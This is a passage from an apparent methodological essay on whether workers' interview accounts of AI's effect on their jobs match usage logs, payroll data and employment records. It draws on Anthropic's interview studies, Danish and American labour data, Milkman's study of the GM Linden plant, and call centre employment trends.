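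The criticism matters most for claims about conduct, such as how much people use AI, whether they check its work, and whether they would retrain or resign. A fifth of the workers in Jacobs's survey said they would refuse 120% of their salary to leave their jobs, but the offer was hypothetical. The criticism also applies to claims about skill. Jerolmack and Khan object to an interview study that relied on unemployed men's statements about the manual work they could do, which the interviewer had no way to test. The oncologist's remark about his rusting intuition has the same weakness.

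Jerolmack and Khan don't want researchers to give up interviews. They accept talk as evidence of behaviour where someone has shown that it predicts behaviour, as polls do for voting. They also don't object to studies that only describe what people think. But many studies of feelings go on to make claims about actions. Nayak and colleagues, for example, describe older workers who kept certain decisions for themselves, but know this only from what the workers told them.

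### Feelings that an observer can't see

Lamont and Swidler (2014) reply in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing* that whether attitudes match behaviour is too narrow a question. They use interviews to learn how people see themselves and others, and what lets them feel they are good and worthwhile.

Someone sitting beside the translator would see her correct a patient leaflet and send it off, but wouldn't learn that the agency used to ring her about such mistakes, or that she now feels nobody can tell how good she is. They might also miss circumstances that shape how she reacts. Lamont and Swidler point out that two people in the same situation may act differently because one has relatives who would help in an emergency.

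Interviewers can ask about self-worth indirectly. Lamont asked people whom they felt similar to, whom they respected and whom they looked down on. An interviewer could ask a developer who now spends his days checking code written by AI the same questions about software testers. His answers would show what he thinks has happened to his own standing.

This reply is convincing for professional identity. If a loan consultant says she no longer feels like a problem solver, watching her at work can't prove her wrong. The reply is only partly convincing for dignity at work. Only the translator can report whether she still feels respected, but the agency's phone records could show whether the calls stopped.

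Talk can also have consequences. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, notes that several replies to Jerolmack and Khan treated talk as a kind of action. A translator who tells students to choose another career may change their lives even if her forecast is wrong.

Lamont and Swidler also admit that interviews encourage people to make their lives sound more coherent than they were. People looking back tend to give their story a direction it didn't have at the time. A translator who has become a teacher may say she expected her translation work to end, when she actually took the teaching job because she was short of money one spring. Interviewers could catch this by talking to the same people twice, but they seldom do.

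### How people describe their use of AI

Anthropic interviewed 1,250 professionals about their use of AI and compared their answers with data on how people use Claude. In the interviews, 65% described AI's main role as augmentation, meaning it collaborates with them on a task, and 35% described it as automation, meaning it does the task for them. But in the usage data, 47% of tasks involved augmentation and 49% automation, with the rest unclassified.

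One explanation is that people think of their work with AI as more collaborative than it is, or describe it inaccurately. Anthropic suggests three others. The interviewees may differ from the people in the usage data, use other companies' AI for some tasks, or rework Claude's answers after the chat ends, which the logs would not show.

Another difference is that the interview figures count people by their main use of AI, while the usage figures count tasks. This alone could produce the whole gap between the two sets of figures.

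| | People | Augmented tasks each | Automated tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly augment | 65 | 6 | 4 |
| Mainly automate | 35 | 2 | 8 |

In this hypothetical group, all 100 workers could describe their main use of AI correctly, with 65% saying "augmenting", even though only 460 of their 1,000 tasks (46%) involved augmentation. The published gap is therefore weak evidence that anyone misdescribed their work.

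The interviews themselves provide better evidence of a mismatch. All 125 creative workers said they wanted to stay in control of what they made, but many also described AI making creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". A closed question about whether control mattered would have shown only that all 125 agreed. Interviews can reveal a gap between what people value and what they do if the interviewees notice it and are willing to admit it.

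A stricter test compares each person's account with that person's own logs. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this for personal questions rather than work. Fifty-two people donated their chat histories, about 140,000 prompts, and the researchers looked for requests that AI make a judgment or decision for the user. Participants underestimated how often they made such requests, and many were surprised and dissatisfied when they saw the results. People may be more accurate about their jobs than about something as sensitive as their relationships. Researchers could test this by asking translators how much of their work starts as a machine draft and then checking their files.

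### What workers can't know

Workers may not know that their employer uses AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares 2024 surveys of European workers and companies. Slovenian companies reported using AI about as often as German and Austrian ones, but Slovenian workers reported using generative AI about half as often as workers in those countries. In some industries, companies probably ran AI where staff didn't see it. In fewer cases, workers reported much more use than companies did, probably because they had brought in their own tools, like the physician assistant who used ChatGPT on her phone. The surveys also asked about different kinds of AI, which would account for some of the mismatch.

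Workers find it just as hard to know why they lost a job. In early 2026, Gallup asked unemployed Americans who had been laid off to give the main reason in their own words, and only 1% named AI or automation (James and Pendell, *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*). Many gave reasons such as restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, but AI could have influenced any of these decisions without the worker hearing about it.

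Workers can also make the opposite mistake, blaming AI for lost work it didn't cause. The content strategist in India blamed his employer's AI tool for his shrinking workload, but the employer may simply have had fewer orders.

### Whether the most exposed workers worry most

Maxim Massenkoff and Saffron Huang at Anthropic used the company's 80,508 interviews of Claude users to test whether people in jobs more exposed to AI, such as programmers, worry more about being replaced than people in less exposed jobs, such as teachers. They had Claude infer each person's occupation and judge whether the person said that AI was already replacing their role or soon would. They then compared these judgments with a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI.

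Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) counts a task towards an occupation's exposure if a language model could do it and people already use Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that people automate get full weight, and tasks they do together with Claude get half. Exposure also depends on how much time each task takes. If automated tasks made up 40% of a job's time, shared tasks 20% and tasks without AI 40%, its exposure would be 40% + 10% = 50%.

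The share of people who reported a threat to their job rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in exposure. People in the most exposed quarter reported a threat three times as often as people in the least exposed quarter. Both figures can be true if few people reported a threat. For example, a rise from 3% to 9% is threefold but only six percentage points.

How threatened people felt also varied with how AI had changed the speed of their work. Among those whose work had not slowed down, the people who reported the largest gains in speed were the most likely to feel threatened. People whose work AI had slowed down were also worried, including some artists and writers who found the tools too rigid to use but feared that AI would take their market anyway.

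Claude inferred occupations from passing remarks, so it could have got some of them wrong. For example, it might mistake a florist who mentions fixing her shop's website for a software developer. Random mistakes would make the link between exposure and worry look weaker than it is. But the mistakes may not be random. If someone says that AI will take over coding, Claude could use that one remark to label them both a programmer and worried, which would make the link look stronger.

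Even an accurate link would show only that people worry more where AI is already in use, not that they will lose their jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, used American payroll data up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while in less exposed occupations it had grown by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

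This fits the interviews, in which early-career workers were more worried. But the gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, so it mostly affected applicants rather than young workers who already had jobs. AI may not be the only cause, because the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used.

### Car workers who were glad to leave

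People can also be wrong about how losing a job will feel. In *Farewell to the Factory*, the sociologist Milkman (1997) studied a General Motors plant in Linden, New Jersey, which brought in robots and cut jobs in the 1980s. The company offered production workers cash to leave. Almost 1,000 accepted, and about 3,000 went back to the modernised plant instead.

Milkman followed a group of those who left for five years. Most were earning less than they had at the plant, but almost all said without hesitation that they would make the same choice again. One man, whom she calls Edward Salerno, took about $30,000, roughly a year's pay, and eventually found work in an insurance company's payroll department. For him, leaving a well-paid job was a gain in dignity, because he saw the plant as "a hellhole" where supervisors were "always trying to degrade you".

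These workers had advantages that most displaced workers lack. They chose to leave, they were typically in their thirties, and they lived in an area with low unemployment. The few who had regrets were disproportionately African American, and African Americans did much worse than white workers in the job market outside the plant. Milkman lost touch with some workers, who may have been the ones in the most trouble. She suspects that others were making the best of a decision they couldn't reverse.

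The workers who stayed had expected more than they got. In a two-week course, the company and the union told them that they could stop the assembly line to fix a fault and would have more say in decisions. Most were enthusiastic, and one woman volunteered to speak for her group. But when she stopped the line for 15 or 20 seconds to replace a clip, supervisors came running to ask why. An interviewer who visited right after the course would have recorded hope instead of the disappointment that Milkman found. The waiters who told Ghosh and colleagues that working with AI would raise their social standing could be disappointed too.

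Losing a job involuntarily can do severe harm. Gabriel describes a study of plant closures in which workers who lost their jobs had a 79% higher risk of death that year and an 11% higher risk 20 years later. This evidence doesn't depend on interviews, so it strongly supports workers who describe job loss as more than an inconvenience. But we can't tell from death rates how much of the harm came from lost pay and how much from lost identity or companionship.

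### Records from before and after AI

Ideally, researchers would interview the same workers before and after AI takes over their main tasks, and compare both accounts with records. Studies of AI at work have so far done only parts of this. Ehsan and colleagues spent a year with the radiation oncology staff but seem to have interviewed each person only once.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) had much better records. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to data on pay and hours. AI chatbots had no significant effect on either in any of the occupations, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 1%. This is strong evidence that the chatbots of that period were not yet cutting pay. But data on pay and hours give little evidence about lost skill or recognition, and the study doesn't cover the far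 more capable systems of 2026.

Interviewing workers twice would not show whether their accounts are accurate without records to check them against. Jerolmack and Khan make this point about a survey in which teenagers' accounts of how they told right from wrong predicted the behaviour they reported three years later. Because both sets of answers came from the teenagers themselves, the survey showed only that they described themselves consistently, which they might do even if the descriptions were wrong. Similarly, a translator who says in two interviews that she is getting less work is more convincing if her invoices also show a decline.

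### Call centre jobs since 2023

The Vienna call centre agents in Oder's 2023 thesis thought automation was a long way off. Employment data offer a rough check on that view. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that the number of call centre workers worldwide peaked in December 2023 and was 5.3% lower by October 2026. The number had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest one.

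The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centres stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing, so a general slump probably doesn't explain the change there. The agents now look too confident about their industry, though the timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused the decline.

They may still have been right about their own jobs. A fall of 5.3% is about one job in 19, and a call centre can shrink that much by not replacing people who leave. The global figure also combines countries that differ widely, so agents in Vienna and Manila could make the same prediction and only one of them might be right. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing is still growing in the Philippines, where the industry, including IT services, employed about 1.9 million people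 in 2025.

Revelio Labs also tracked call centre workers in middle-income countries as they changed jobs. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Job records can show that a former agent now earns less in a shop, but an interviewer would have to ask whether she misses the callers or, like Salerno, is relieved to have left.
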